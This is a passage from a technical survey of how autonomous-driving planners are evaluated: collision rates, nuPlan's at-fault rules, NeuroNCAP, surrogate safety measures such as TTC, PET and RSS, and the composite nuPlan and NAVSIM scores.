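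The collision rate also doesn't measure whether a plan stays on the road. UniAD's adjustment step reduced its collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51%, but the share of plans crossing a road boundary rose from 1.72% to 7.83%, because the step moved the path away from other vehicles without checking for road boundaries. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise warns that a plan can leave the road and still have a collision rate of zero.

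Current papers still use different methods. *SparseDrive* (2024) replaced the grid with a direct test of overlap between boxes that turn with the vehicle, and Ding and colleagues follow its procedure. Their table lists UniAD's collision rate as 0.62% after one second and 0.58% after two. The share of plans that have hit something by a given time cannot fall as time passes, so these figures are probably still averages over time steps. *ExploreVLA* (2026) uses both older protocols, from ST-P3 and UniAD.

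The differences between planners are also very small. Zhai and colleagues point out that the gap between 0.19% for their camera-less network and 0.14% for VAD is two or three samples out of 4,819. Ding and colleagues report cutting DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 0.08% to 0.04%, a difference of about two plans on a test set of this size.

### Deciding who is at fault

In closed-loop tests with replayed traffic, a recorded car may drive into the ego vehicle because it cannot react. nuPlan therefore penalises only at-fault collisions, meaning those that a properly working planner should have prevented. It sorts contacts into five classes:

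| Contact | At fault? |
|---|---|
| The ego vehicle is stationary | No |
| The other road user or object is stationary | Yes |
| The front of the moving ego vehicle hits a moving road user | Yes |
| A moving road user hits the ego vehicle from behind | No |
| Two moving road users touch side to side | Only if the ego vehicle is in an intersection or not fully within one lane |

nuPlan's documentation gives the lane condition for side impacts, and Dauner and colleagues add the intersection. One at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist reduces the collision sub-score to 0. Hitting a single object such as a traffic cone reduces it to 0.5, and hitting more than one reduces it to 0. The sub-score is a gate, so one cone halves the scenario's total. A parked car counts as a vehicle, so hitting it costs the whole score.

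These classes require thresholds. According to Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics*, Autoware's version treats anything slower than 0.05 m/s as stopped and counts an object as behind the ego vehicle if it is more than 150 degrees from straight ahead. Woven Planet's toolkit instead classifies a contact by which edge of the ego vehicle has the longest overlap with the other box. The same collision at a corner can therefore count as a front impact in one system and a side impact in another.

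Most of the collisions that these rules excuse seem to result from the replay. *AETHER* (2026), a simulator built from reconstructed street scenes, ran four planners with replayed traffic and again with reactive traffic. Of 200 not-at-fault collisions with vehicles under replay, 98% were impacts from behind. In only 6% of them had the ego vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s² in the previous two seconds, and in 10% it was stationary. With reactive traffic, not-at-fault collisions fell by 0.28 per run. At-fault collisions rose by 0.04 per run, too little to distinguish from no change.

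If the planner had been blamed for all these impacts, the collision rate would mostly have reflected the replay rather than the planner's driving. However, excusing every impact from behind lets some bad driving go unpenalised. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, with another car 10 m behind it at the same speed, and brakes at 8 m/s² for no reason. It stops after 6.25 m. A follower that reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 18.3 m to stop but has only 16.25 m, so it hits the ego vehicle at 5 m/s. The sudden braking caused the crash, but nuPlan records no at-fault collision because the ego vehicle was stationary at impact. The planner loses only comfort points.

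A planner that stops in the middle of an intersection is also not counted at fault when a crossing car hits it. The rule for side impacts has a gap too. An ego vehicle that brushes against a cyclist while squeezing past in a wide lane is not counted at fault, because it is fully within one lane.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* uses a stricter version of the rules that closes some of these gaps. The ego vehicle is at fault for any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist, and for being hit from behind while changing lanes. To count as changing lanes, it must drift sideways by more than 0.3 m and its bounding box must overlap at least two lane lines. The rules still don't penalise needless braking within a lane.

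The rules can also count a collision as at fault when the planner did not cause it. The simulator contains only the road users that the recording vehicle could see. If a parked truck hid a car until the human driver had passed the truck, the car's box appears only at that point in the recording. A planner that has driven faster than the human may already have reached that spot when the box appears directly in front of it. The rules count the resulting front impact as at fault. Dauner and colleagues mention this problem when they report an at-fault rate of about 2% for their planner PDM-Hybrid. In the same test, a replay of the human drivers' motion scored 99 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, so even the human drivers appear to have caused a few.

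### How hard the vehicle hits

A plain collision rate counts a touch at walking pace the same as a crash at full speed. A car has 64 times as much kinetic energy at 40 km/h as at 5 km/h. nuPlan records how much speed the ego vehicle loses in each at-fault collision, but this figure does not affect the score.

Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, built a closed-loop test that gives partial credit for hitting something more slowly. They took 14 nuScenes recordings, inserted a vehicle on a collision course and rendered new camera images as the ego vehicle moved. Without any reaction from the planner, the two collide after about four seconds. The inserted vehicle is either stationary in the ego vehicle's lane, approaching head-on or crossing from the side. Each scenario runs 100 times with small random changes to that vehicle's position, heading and speed. A run's score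 is

```
5                          if there is no collision
4 × max(0, 1 − v_i / v_r)  otherwise
```

Here v_i is the two vehicles' relative speed at impact, and v_r is what that speed would have been if the ego vehicle had not reacted. If v_r is 15 m/s and the planner brakes enough to reduce the impact speed to 6 m/s, the run scores 2.4. A very low-speed collision scores just under 4, so avoiding contact is worth at least one extra point.

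Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD with and without a final step that adjusts the path to avoid predicted obstacles. For comparison, they also tested a simple rule-based planner that drives straight ahead and brakes when an object is less than two seconds away.

| Planner | Crashes, all scenarios | Score, all scenarios | Crashes, head-on | Score, head-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking rule, using UniAD's perception | 69.9% | 2.65 | 100% | 1.80 |
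| UniAD without adjustment | 88.6% | 0.73 | 98.4% | 0.10 |
| UniAD with adjustment | 68.7% | 1.84 | 92.4% | 0.66 |
| VAD without adjustment | 92.5% | 0.66 | 99.6% | 0.04 |
| VAD with adjustment | 50.7% | 2.75 | 73.6% | 1.44 |

Steering is the only way to avoid the head-on crash, so the braking rule crashed every time. It still scored higher than VAD with adjustment, which avoided about a quarter of those crashes, because braking cut the impact speed by about 45%. VAD's successful runs contribute 1.32 of its 1.44 points. The other 0.12 points come from its crashes, where the impact speed was on average at most about 4% lower than it would have been without any reaction.

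VAD would rank first here on collision rate alone, but the braking rule gets a better NeuroNCAP score. That seems reasonable because collision energy grows with the square of speed. If the speed reductions were similar from run to run, the braking rule's crashes would involve about 30% of the original energy, compared with nearly 70% for VAD, even when VAD's runs without a crash are counted as zero.

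The score measures how much the planner reduced the impact speed, not how much harm remained. Suppose the ego vehicle and an oncoming car each travel at 10 m/s. If the ego vehicle stops before the crash, the impact speed falls from 20 to 10 m/s and the run scores 2. Driving into a stationary car at 10 m/s without braking scores 0, although the impact speed is the same. The test also leaves out pedestrians, for whom impact speed matters most, because the renderer cannot handle bodies that change shape.

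A simpler measure is collision speed, the ego vehicle's average speed at the moment of impact. In the final tests by Huang and colleagues, DriveVLM-RL had a collision speed of 1.75 km/h, compared with 10.09 km/h for the strongest comparable planner. Collision speed should be reported with the number of collisions, because the average can rise when a planner becomes safer. For example, if a planner has eight crashes at 2 m/s and two at 12 m/s, its average is 4 m/s. If an update prevents the eight slower crashes, the average rises to 12 m/s.

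Average collision speed also depends on the denominator. Huang and colleagues averaged it over every time step during training, counting steps without a crash as zero. An average of 0.04 km/h could therefore come from one crash at 40 km/h in 1,000 time steps, but they interpret that value for the planner ASAP-PPO as a sign that it touched objects very gently.

### What a low rate leaves out

A planner that misses a pedestrian by 5 cm at 50 km/h has the same collision count as one that leaves 3 m. If the pedestrian had walked slightly faster, the first planner would have hit them. A single run of each recorded scene cannot separate good driving from luck. Repeating each scene with random variations, as in NeuroNCAP, helps because a planner that narrowly avoids a collision in one run will probably crash in some of the others.

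A low rate may also mean the scenes were easy. The nuScenes recordings show ordinary driving without crashes, and a planner can get through most of them without reacting to anyone. In Ding and colleagues' results, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive have the same open-loop collision rate on nuScenes, 0.08%, although SparseDrive crashes far more often on NeuroNCAP, where every scene requires a reaction. Because failures are so rare on the easier test, an evaluator needs a very large number of scenes to tell two planners apart.

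A planner sometimes has a low collision rate because the vehicle hardly drove. Of the twelve planners that Huang and colleagues compared during training, VLM-SR had the lowest share of episodes with a collision, 2.4%. Its average speed was 1.5 km/h, slower than a person walks, and it covered 53 m per episode.

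## Measuring how close a collision came

Traffic engineers have long counted near misses as well as crashes, because near misses are far more common. They measure how close two road users came to colliding as a distance, a time or a braking effort. Planner benchmarks use several of these measures. Each one relies on an assumption about what the road users would have done next, and each fails to detect some dangerous situations that another would detect.

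### Minimum distance

Minimum distance is the smallest gap between the ego vehicle and anything else during a run. The evaluator takes a minimum twice, over road users i and over time steps t:

```
d_min = min over t ( min over i ( gap between the ego vehicle and i at time t ) )
```

The gap should be measured between the nearest points of the two bounding boxes. Some evaluators use the distance between centres because it is easier to compute, but the same gap can then give different distances depending on how the vehicles are positioned. If two cars, each 5 m long and 2 m wide, are 0.3 m apart, their centres are 2.3 m apart when the cars are side by side and 5.3 m apart when they are nose to tail. On a bend, a straight line can also misrepresent the gap to the vehicle ahead. *CommonRoad-CriMe* (Lin and Althoff, 2023), a toolbox of such measures, therefore calculates the gap along the centre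 line of the lane, from one car's front bumper to the other's rear bumper.

Minimum distance does not account for speed. A vehicle that passes a parked car with 0.8 m to spare has the same minimum distance at 3 m/s as at 15 m/s. If the parked car's door opens when the ego vehicle is 10 m away, the ego vehicle reaches it in 3.3 seconds at the lower speed and 0.7 seconds at the higher speed. *Criticality Metrics* (Westhofen, 2026), a catalogue of more than forty measures, lists no accepted danger threshold for minimum distance and no empirical study of its validity.

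Minimum distance also rewards caution without limit. Suppose a van is parked 60 m ahead on an otherwise empty road. A planner that passes it with 1 m to spare scores 1 m, and one that stops close behind it and waits scores perhaps 3 m. A planner that stops 40 m back and never moves again scores 40 m, the best result of the three.

Treating distance as a minimum requirement instead of maximising it avoids this. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) train a planner to score candidate speeds, labelling each with the minimum distance it would leave to other moving road users along the planned path. At run time, the planner rules out speeds whose safety scores are below a threshold and can then choose the fastest of the rest, so distance beyond the threshold gives a speed no advantage.

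### Following another vehicle

Three measures bring in speed. Let g be the bumper-to-bumper gap, vₑ the ego vehicle's speed and vₗ the speed of the vehicle ahead:

```
time to collision       TTC   = g / (vₑ − vₗ)          if vₑ > vₗ, otherwise infinite
time headway            THW   = g / vₑ
required deceleration   a_req = (vₑ − vₗ)² / (2g)      if vₑ > vₗ, otherwise 0
```

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two vehicles touch if both keep their present speed and heading. Time headway is the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the point where the vehicle ahead is now. Required deceleration is the gentlest constant braking that would avoid contact, assuming the vehicle ahead holds its speed and the ego vehicle brakes immediately.

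| Situation | Gap | TTC | Headway | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cars at 20 m/s | 5 m | Infinite | 0.25 s | 0 |
| 15 m/s behind a car at 10 m/s | 10 m | 2 s | 0.67 s | 1.25 m/s² |
| 20 m/s towards a stopped car | 40 m | 2 s | 2 s | 5 m/s² |
| 0.5 m/s towards a stopped car | 0.5 m | 1 s | 1 s | 0.25 m/s² |

In the first row, the gap between the cars is not shrinking, so TTC is infinite even though they are one car length apart at 72 km/h. If the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² and the ego vehicle does nothing, they collide 1.3 seconds later. The danger does show up in the headway, which at 0.25 seconds is illegal in Germany, Sweden and Austria. According to Westhofen's catalogue, Germany recommends 1.8 seconds and fines drivers below 0.9, Sweden recommends 3 and fines them below 1, and Austria recommends 2 and fines them below 0.4.

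A variant of TTC assumes constant acceleration instead of constant speed. *Metrics and Models to Evaluate Driving Safety*, a presentation by LeBlanc, Liu and colleagues for the US road-safety regulator, calls it TTCa. In the example, TTCa drops from infinity to 1.3 seconds as soon as the car ahead brakes, but it still gives no warning beforehand.

Headway has the opposite weakness, because it does not depend on the speed of the vehicle ahead. A car travelling at 20 m/s with a 40 m gap has a headway of 2 seconds whether the vehicle ahead is moving at the same speed or standing still.

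The second and third rows have the same TTC, but the third requires four times as much braking. Required deceleration equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC, so a TTC of 2 seconds is more serious at higher closing speeds. On one scale in Westhofen's catalogue, 6 m/s² or more counts as emergency braking. Lin and Althoff also include the brake threat number, which is the required deceleration divided by the maximum the vehicle can achieve. If the required deceleration is 5 m/s², the brake threat number is about 0.6 on a dry road that allows 8 m/s². On snow that allows 3 m/s², it is 1.7, so braking alone cannot prevent the crash.

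Assuming instant braking makes these figures optimistic. If the ego vehicle in the second row takes one second to react, the gap shrinks to 5 m and the required deceleration doubles to 2.5 m/s².

### Crossing paths

TTC works less well when road users approach from the side or the road bends. On a bend with a 50 m radius, a car at 10 m/s that kept its present heading would be about 4 m out of its lane after two seconds. A constant-heading projection can therefore predict a head-on collision with an oncoming car when both drivers are following the road. It can also miss danger. The vehicle passing the parked car at 0.8 m has an infinite TTC at either speed, because its projected path never touches the car.

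For crossing traffic, engineers often use post-encroachment time (PET). They mark the area where two paths cross and measure how long it stays empty between the first road user's exit and the second one's entry:

```
PET = t_entry(second road user) − t_exit(first road user)
```

If the ego vehicle clears a crossing after 4.0 seconds and a cyclist enters it after 5.2 seconds, the post-encroachment time (PET) is 1.2 seconds. Published thresholds for a critical encounter are 1 or 1.5 seconds, and researchers regard a PET of more than 2 seconds as normal. PET requires no prediction because it is calculated only from what happened. *PRISA* (2026), which describes a roadside monitoring system, recommends time-to-collision (TTC) for rear-end conflicts and PET for crossing conflicts.

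However, PET can be high even when only emergency braking prevented a collision. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes hard, stops just short of the crossing area as a cyclist rides through, and waits three seconds before moving on. PET is then more than three seconds, and the encounter counts as normal. PET is also undefined if the second road user enters the crossing area before the first has left, as happens in some of the worst cases.

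### The safe distance of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. The rules specify how large a gap the ego vehicle needs to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead if that vehicle suddenly brakes as hard as it can and the ego vehicle keeps accelerating for a response time ρ before braking.

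```
d_RSS = vₑ·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (vₑ + a·ρ)² / (2·bₑ) − vₗ² / (2·bₗ)
```

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. The term a is the strongest acceleration the ego vehicle might use during the response time, bₑ is the braking it is certain to achieve afterwards, and bₗ is the hardest braking of the vehicle ahead. The first two terms of the formula give the distance the ego vehicle covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the vehicle ahead.

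With ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², bₑ = 4 m/s² and bₗ = 8 m/s², two cars at 20 m/s need a gap of 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. The 5 m gap in the table is far below this, although its TTC is infinite. The other three situations also violate the rule, including the creeping car, which needs 2.3 m.

The required gap depends heavily on the parameters. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 1 m/s² and ego braking of 6 m/s², the same two cars need only 20 m. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *VLM-CASE* that snow can cut tyre grip by half or more. Halving both braking rates in the first example raises the required gap from 56.5 to 92 m. Yang and colleagues argue that no fixed set of parameters suits all conditions, because values cautious enough for ice would severely restrict driving on dry asphalt. They instead use a model that uses the camera image to adjust the required distances for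 road surface and visibility.

RSS has a separate formula for sideways distance, and LeBlanc and colleagues explain that a moment counts as unsafe only if both the sideways and lengthwise distances are too short. Cars in neighbouring lanes can therefore drive side by side. The sideways formula uses the vehicles' sideways speeds, so an ego vehicle driving straight past a parked car needs the same clearance at 3 m/s as at 15 m/s.

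An evaluator can report the share of time a planner spends inside the RSS distance. A planner that stops far from everyone also does well on this measure, but once the gap exceeds the RSS distance, stopping even farther back doesn't improve its score.

### Where to put the threshold

Benchmarks usually convert these measures into a pass or a fail. nuPlan projects the bounding boxes of the ego vehicle and other road users forward in 0.1-second steps for up to three seconds, keeping each at its present speed and heading. TTC is the time of the first overlap, or infinity if there is none. nuPlan checks road users ahead and crossing traffic, and also checks those alongside when the ego vehicle is in an intersection or not fully within one lane. A planner passes if TTC stays above 0.95 seconds throughout the run, and the result is one weighted part of the composite score.

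A lowest TTC of 1 second therefore earns the same score as one of 10 seconds. A planner that swerves round a stopped car at 20 m/s can meet the threshold with a TTC of 1 second, when stopping in time would have required braking at 10 m/s², about the limit of good tyres on a dry road. In the earlier scene with the parked van, the planner is on course for a head-on crash 5.3 seconds into the plan, so its TTC at 4 seconds is 1.3 seconds. A threshold of 1.5 seconds would flag the danger, but one of 0.95 seconds would not.

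A low threshold does produce fewer false alarms than one of two or three seconds, because the assumption of constant speed and heading becomes less realistic the further ahead it reaches. On the 50 m bend, the projected path of a car at 10 m/s strays only about 0.9 m from its lane in 0.95 seconds. The thresholds in Westhofen's catalogue range from 1 to 3 seconds, and the right choice depends partly on how many false alarms an evaluator will accept.

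TTC also gives little information at low speed. A car that creeps up to another at 0.5 m/s and stops half a metre away never has a TTC below 1 second, and once it stops its TTC is infinite. Motional's engineers ran into this problem when they developed DriveIRL, a planner that learns from human driving how to choose among candidate trajectories. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) kept the 0.95-second limit for TTC and added a tailgating measure, which records when the ego vehicle comes within 1.5 m of the vehicle ahead. They chose their thresholds by examining expert driving, then adjusted them after road tests in Las Vegas.

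They compared planners in 3,000 simulated ten-second scenarios with replayed traffic:

| Planner | Collision rate | Tailgating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 0% | 0% |
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| DriveIRL without safety filter | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| IDM | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Constant speed along the lane | 16.1% | 16.6% |

For the constant-speed planner, counting tailgating adds almost no information, since the planner hits most of the vehicles it comes close to. For the better planners, tailgating is about four to six times as common as collisions, so counting it gives the evaluator more events to compare. The safety filter, which works much like RSS, rejects a trajectory if following it for one second and then braking would bring the ego vehicle within 1.5 m of a vehicle ahead that brakes at 3.5 m/s².

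Phan-Minh and colleagues also removed inputs from the planner and tested it on a separate set of 1,000 scenarios. Without TTC, collisions rose from 0.1% to 5.5%. Without the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, collisions rose only to 0.4%, but tailgating more than doubled, from 1.5% to 3.5%. This supports their view that TTC and distance complement each other. Even together, the two tests miss the cars in the first row of the earlier table, which are 5 m apart and not closing, but a headway limit would catch them.

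A graded score avoids a sudden jump at the threshold. For red lights and stop signs, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues compute the deceleration needed to stop at the line, v²/(2d), where v is the vehicle's speed and d is its distance to the line. The score is 1 if comfortable braking is enough, and falls linearly to 0 at the hardest braking they allow.

### Summarising many runs

Averaging minimum distance across runs can hide near misses. If a planner's minimum distance is 60 m in one run and 0.2 m in another, its mean is 30.1 m. A planner with a minimum distance of 10 m in both runs has a mean of only 10 m, although it never comes close to a collision.

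If no other road user comes within range of the sensors or simulator, the evaluator knows only that the minimum distance exceeded that range. Statisticians call such a value censored. TTC is also censored when nuPlan finds no overlap within three seconds and records it as infinite. To compute an average, the evaluator must replace each censored value with an arbitrary number.

Suppose a planner completes ten runs. The minimum distances in seven of them are 0.4, 0.9, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 and 8 m, and nobody appears in the other three.

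| Treatment of the three empty runs | Mean | Median | Share below 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 3.0 m | 2 m | 29% |
| Counted as 50 m | 17.1 m | 4 m | 20% |
| Counted as 100 m | 32.1 m | 4 m | 20% |

The mean grows tenfold solely because of how empty runs are recorded. The median and the share of runs below 1 m do not depend on the number chosen for empty runs, but they change if the evaluator drops those runs. It therefore helps to report how many runs contained an encounter.

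Low percentiles are useful for the same reason. If the 5th percentile of minimum distance is 0.6 m, one run in twenty came at least that close. Estimating low percentiles takes many runs, since the 5th percentile of twenty runs depends on only one or two of them.

Some evaluators average the inverse of time to collision, 1/TTC. Values of 0.5, 1 and 10 seconds become 2, 1 and 0.1, and an infinite TTC, as on an empty road, becomes 0. Empty roads therefore don't make the average infinite, and the most dangerous moments dominate it.

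These summaries use only the worst moment of each run, but two others in Westhofen's catalogue account for duration. Time-exposed TTC is the total time that TTC is below a threshold, and time-integrated TTC also counts how far below the threshold it is. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, a run that spends two seconds at a TTC of 1.4 seconds has an exposure of 2 seconds and an integral of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. A run that spends half a second at a TTC of 0.5 seconds has an exposure of 0.5 seconds and an integral of 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5. The second run was probably more dangerous, but it scores higher only on the integral.

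Traffic density affects all of these figures. A planner that drives through a traffic jam has more small gaps than one on an empty road, so LeBlanc and colleagues advise evaluators to adjust for exposure to congestion. They also warn against rewarding a manoeuvre that avoids one vehicle by creating an equal or greater risk of hitting another. Taking the minimum over all road users guards against this if it includes vehicles behind and beside the ego vehicle.

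### Do near misses predict crashes?

The argument for these measures is that near misses and crashes have related causes, as *HERMES* (2026) states in a study of conflicts at intersections. Researchers often draw a pyramid with a few fatal crashes at the top, then injuries and property damage, and a broad base of near misses and ordinary encounters. If the proportions between these levels were stable, researchers could estimate the risk of fatal crashes by counting events near the base. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) presents the pyramid as the basis for using near misses in place of crash records.

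Much of the evidence compares places. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) matched hard-braking events from cars connected to Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia, covering about 166,000 road segments and 1.7 million crashes. Hard braking is a sign of an evasive manoeuvre and doesn't directly measure how close a collision came, but it is much easier to observe at this scale. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many segments as crashes did.

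They then fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard model for crash counts, controlling for traffic volume, road type, number of lanes, ramps and curvature. Segments with more hard braking had higher crash rates in both states, and the link was statistically significant. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithm is natural, a doubled rate of hard braking goes with 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. In California, the expected crash rate is about 3.5 times as high on segments with a ramp.

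Li, Shahane and colleagues illustrate their result with a freeway merge in California that had more than 80 crashes in ten years and over 70 times the average rate of hard braking for the state's freeways. By the same calculation, that much extra braking accounts for only about 9% more crashes. In the model, the ramps account for far more of the merge's danger. Because the braking data came from a recent month and the crash data from earlier years, the study can detect only persistent risks, such as a badly designed junction.

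*Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk* (2026) likewise concludes that data from connected vehicles can give an early indication of elevated risk and complement crash records. For TTC and PET, *PRISA* cites validation studies in which conflicts in simulated traffic correlated significantly with real crashes at intersections with traffic lights. Older evidence is weaker. In the 1978 study by Allen and colleagues that introduced PET, it correlated more strongly with past collisions than the other measures they tried, but according to Westhofen the correlation was not statistically significant.

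In *Simulating the Unseen*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) question how much such correlations can support, because the link between near misses and crashes changes with the setting, the threshold and the study design. Many encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds end safely, and researchers have not agreed on which values indicate danger, except for very low ones. Li, Cao and colleagues consider near-miss measures reliable for ranking situations by severity but not for estimating absolute risk. The same measure and model gave coefficients for Virginia and California that differ by a factor of more than ten, which fits this argument.

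Some researchers try to estimate absolute risk with extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the most dangerous near misses and extends it to the point of collision. Suppose 10% of encounters have a TTC below 2 seconds and 1% have one below 1 second. If the share keeps falling tenfold per second, 0.1% of encounters end in a crash. If people instead react most strongly at the last moment and the share falls a hundredfold over the final second, 0.01% end in a crash. Both curves fit the observed data. Li, Cao and colleagues object that such assumptions about the tail are strong and hard to check.

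This research compares roads used by human drivers. A road with many near misses may well be dangerous, but a planner with few near misses is not necessarily safe. Human near misses and crashes can share causes such as distraction, whereas a planner may keep well away from every vehicle it detects and still hit one it fails to detect.

Direct evidence from automated vehicles is scarcer. In *Scaling Planning for Automated Driving using Simplistic Synthetic Data* (2023), Stoll, Mazzola and colleagues trained a planner for Bosch in a simple simulator and repeatedly tested it in a car on roundabouts and country roads in Germany. They found that inverse TTC, violations of the safe following distance and collisions in simulation were good indicators of safe driving on the road, while displacement errors were often unsuitable. This is the judgement of experienced engineers working on one planner,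 and they report no correlation figures. They also had to keep extending the simulator because some failures appeared only on the road. For example, vehicles in a nearby car park disturbed the planner until the engineers added parked vehicles to its simulated training scenes.

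## Combining safety and progress in the nuPlan and NAVSIM scores

Because a planner can improve its collision rate or minimum distance simply by driving less, nuPlan and NAVSIM combine safety and progress in a single score. nuPlan's closed-loop score (CLS), NAVSIM's Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) and the extended version in NAVSIM v2 (EPDMS) share one form:

```
score = (gate₁ × gate₂ × …) × (w₁·s₁ + w₂·s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)
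```

Every gate and every sub-score s lies between 0 and 1, and w is the sub-score's weight. A poor sub-score lowers the total in proportion to its weight, but a gate of 0 makes the total 0. The evaluator scores each scene and averages the scores. Papers give the result on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100.

PDMS takes its name from the family of planners that includes PDM-Closed, which uses almost the same formula to choose among its candidate trajectories.

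### The components

| Component | Possible values | CLS | PDMS | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 0, ½, 1 | Gate | Gate | Gate |
| Drivable area | 0, 1 | Gate | Gate | Gate |
| Driving direction | 0, ½, 1 | Gate | – | Gate |
| Minimum progress | 0, 1 | Gate | – | – |
| Traffic lights | 0, 1 | – | – | Gate |
| Ego progress | 0 to 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 0, 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
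| Speed limit | 0 to 1 | 4 | – | – |
| Comfort | 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lane keeping | 0, 1 | – | – | 2 |
| Extended comfort | 0, 1 | – | – | 2 |
| Sum of weights | | 16 | 12 | 16 |

The collision gate follows the fault rules described earlier. The drivable-area gate falls to 0 if the vehicle leaves the lanes, intersections and parking areas. For driving direction, the evaluator measures how far the vehicle travels in an oncoming lane within one second. Travelling more than 2 m halves the score, and more than 6 m reduces it to 0.

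NAVSIM's TTC threshold is 0.9 seconds, compared with 0.95 in nuPlan. The comfort score is 1 only if acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and turning rates all stay within limits. In the Autoware Foundation's version of EPDMS, for example, the vehicle must brake at less than 4.05 m/s² and accelerate at less than 2.40 m/s².

EPDMS is stricter about smoothness. Its history comfort check includes the vehicle's motion just before the plan begins, so a plan that breaks abruptly with that motion can fail. Extended comfort compares two successive plans where they overlap in time, and fails a planner if their acceleration or turning differs too much. In Autoware's version, the lane-keeping check fails if the vehicle is more than 0.5 m from the centre of its lane for two seconds, except at intersections, during lane changes and in queues.

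PDMS has fewer components than nuPlan's score partly because of the data. In *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues report that they tried sub-scores for driving direction and speed limits but left them out because of technical problems or little effect. They also tried a traffic-light check, but it often flagged the human drivers for running red lights. nuPlan's software infers the state of each light from how the surrounding traffic moves. When Karnchanachari and colleagues checked about 1,000 frames by hand, the inferred state was correct 68.7% of the time.

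### Why some components are gates

A weighted average lets good results make up for bad ones. Suppose nuPlan treated collisions as one more sub-score with a weight of 5. A planner that hit a pedestrian but did everything else perfectly would score 16/21, or 0.76, whereas with a gate it scores 0. Dauner and colleagues therefore reserve gates for behaviour they consider unacceptable and use the average for goals such as progress and comfort. Cao and colleagues add that most components are either 0 or 1 and that multiplying them captures failures that compound.

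The gate values are also multiplied together, so a planner that drives 3 m in an oncoming lane within one second and knocks over a traffic cone keeps at most a quarter of its score.

Karnchanachari and colleagues based nuPlan's thresholds on legal requirements and natural human driving, so a pass means that the drive was lawful or about as smooth as a human's. They call the scoring scheme as a whole an initial proposal, tuned by hand for their own data and simulator.

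NAVSIM's weights of 5, 5 and 2 come from PDM-Closed and the 2023 nuPlan competition. When Dauner and colleagues weighted the sub-scores equally, the top three entries in NAVSIM's 2024 competition kept their places. That is reassuring about the top three, but 143 teams took part, and a stable ranking doesn't show that the weights reflect how much each component matters for safety.

### Three ways to run the test

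A full 15-second nuPlan test requires 150 plans, and nuPlan's competition rules allow one second of computing for each. The vehicle follows only the start of each eight-second plan before the next one replaces it. CLS scores the path the vehicle drove, including any mistakes that accumulated.

NAVSIM v1 scores all of a single four-second plan, including the last second, which a planner in nuPlan would replace long before the vehicle reached it.

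The choice of scenes has a large effect on PDMS. Across the unfiltered dataset, a planner that holds its speed and heading scores 79, while the human drivers score 91. Dauner and colleagues removed scenes where this simple planner scored above 80, and its average fell to 22. They also removed scenes where the human driver scored below 80, to exclude faulty labels. A human who failed the collision, drivable-area or TTC check would score at most 58, so none of those scenes remain. The human drivers' perfect averages on these three checks in NAVSIM's standard test set therefore result from this filtering.

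Cao and colleagues placed the starting points for the second stage of NAVSIM v2 around the human driver's position after four seconds. They spaced the points every 0.5 m sideways, up to 2 m on each side, and every 5 m along the road, over the range a vehicle could reach by braking or accelerating at 4 m/s². They gave each point a plausible heading and recent motion taken from human driving, and discarded points where the vehicle would already fail a gate, which left about twelve per scene.

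The evaluator scores the planner's new plan from each point and combines the results:

```
weight of point i:   wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / (2σ²)),   σ² = 0.1
stage 2 score:       s₂ = Σ wᵢ·s₂ᵢ / Σ wᵢ
final score:         s₁ × s₂
```

Here dᵢ is the distance from point i to where the planner's first plan ended, and s₂ᵢ is the EPDMS of the plan that starts there. Suppose the first plan ends between two neighbouring points, 0.2 m from one and 0.3 m from the other. If distances are in metres, these two points have about 92% of the weight. A planner that scores 0.8 in the first stage and 0.7 in the second gets 0.56 overall.

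Two-stage scores are much lower than single-stage ones because of the multiplication and the harder scenes. Some papers calculate EPDMS on NAVSIM v1's scenes without the second stage, which Cao and colleagues discourage. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested the planner ReCogDrive-2B both ways, and it scored 0.854 in the single-stage version and 0.270 in the official two-stage test.

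### Forgiving what the human driver also did

EPDMS ignores an infraction if the human driver committed the same kind in the same scene. Autoware's documentation writes the rule as a filter on each component m:

```
filtered score = 1                     if the human's score on m is 0
                 the planner's score   otherwise
```

The filter applies to gates and weighted sub-scores alike, except extended comfort, for which it makes no allowance.

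Cao and colleagues give two reasons for the rule. Labels are sometimes wrong, as with the traffic lights, and breaking a traffic rule is sometimes right. Their example of the second is a driver who briefly enters the opposite lane to get round an obstacle, as in the scene with the parked van.

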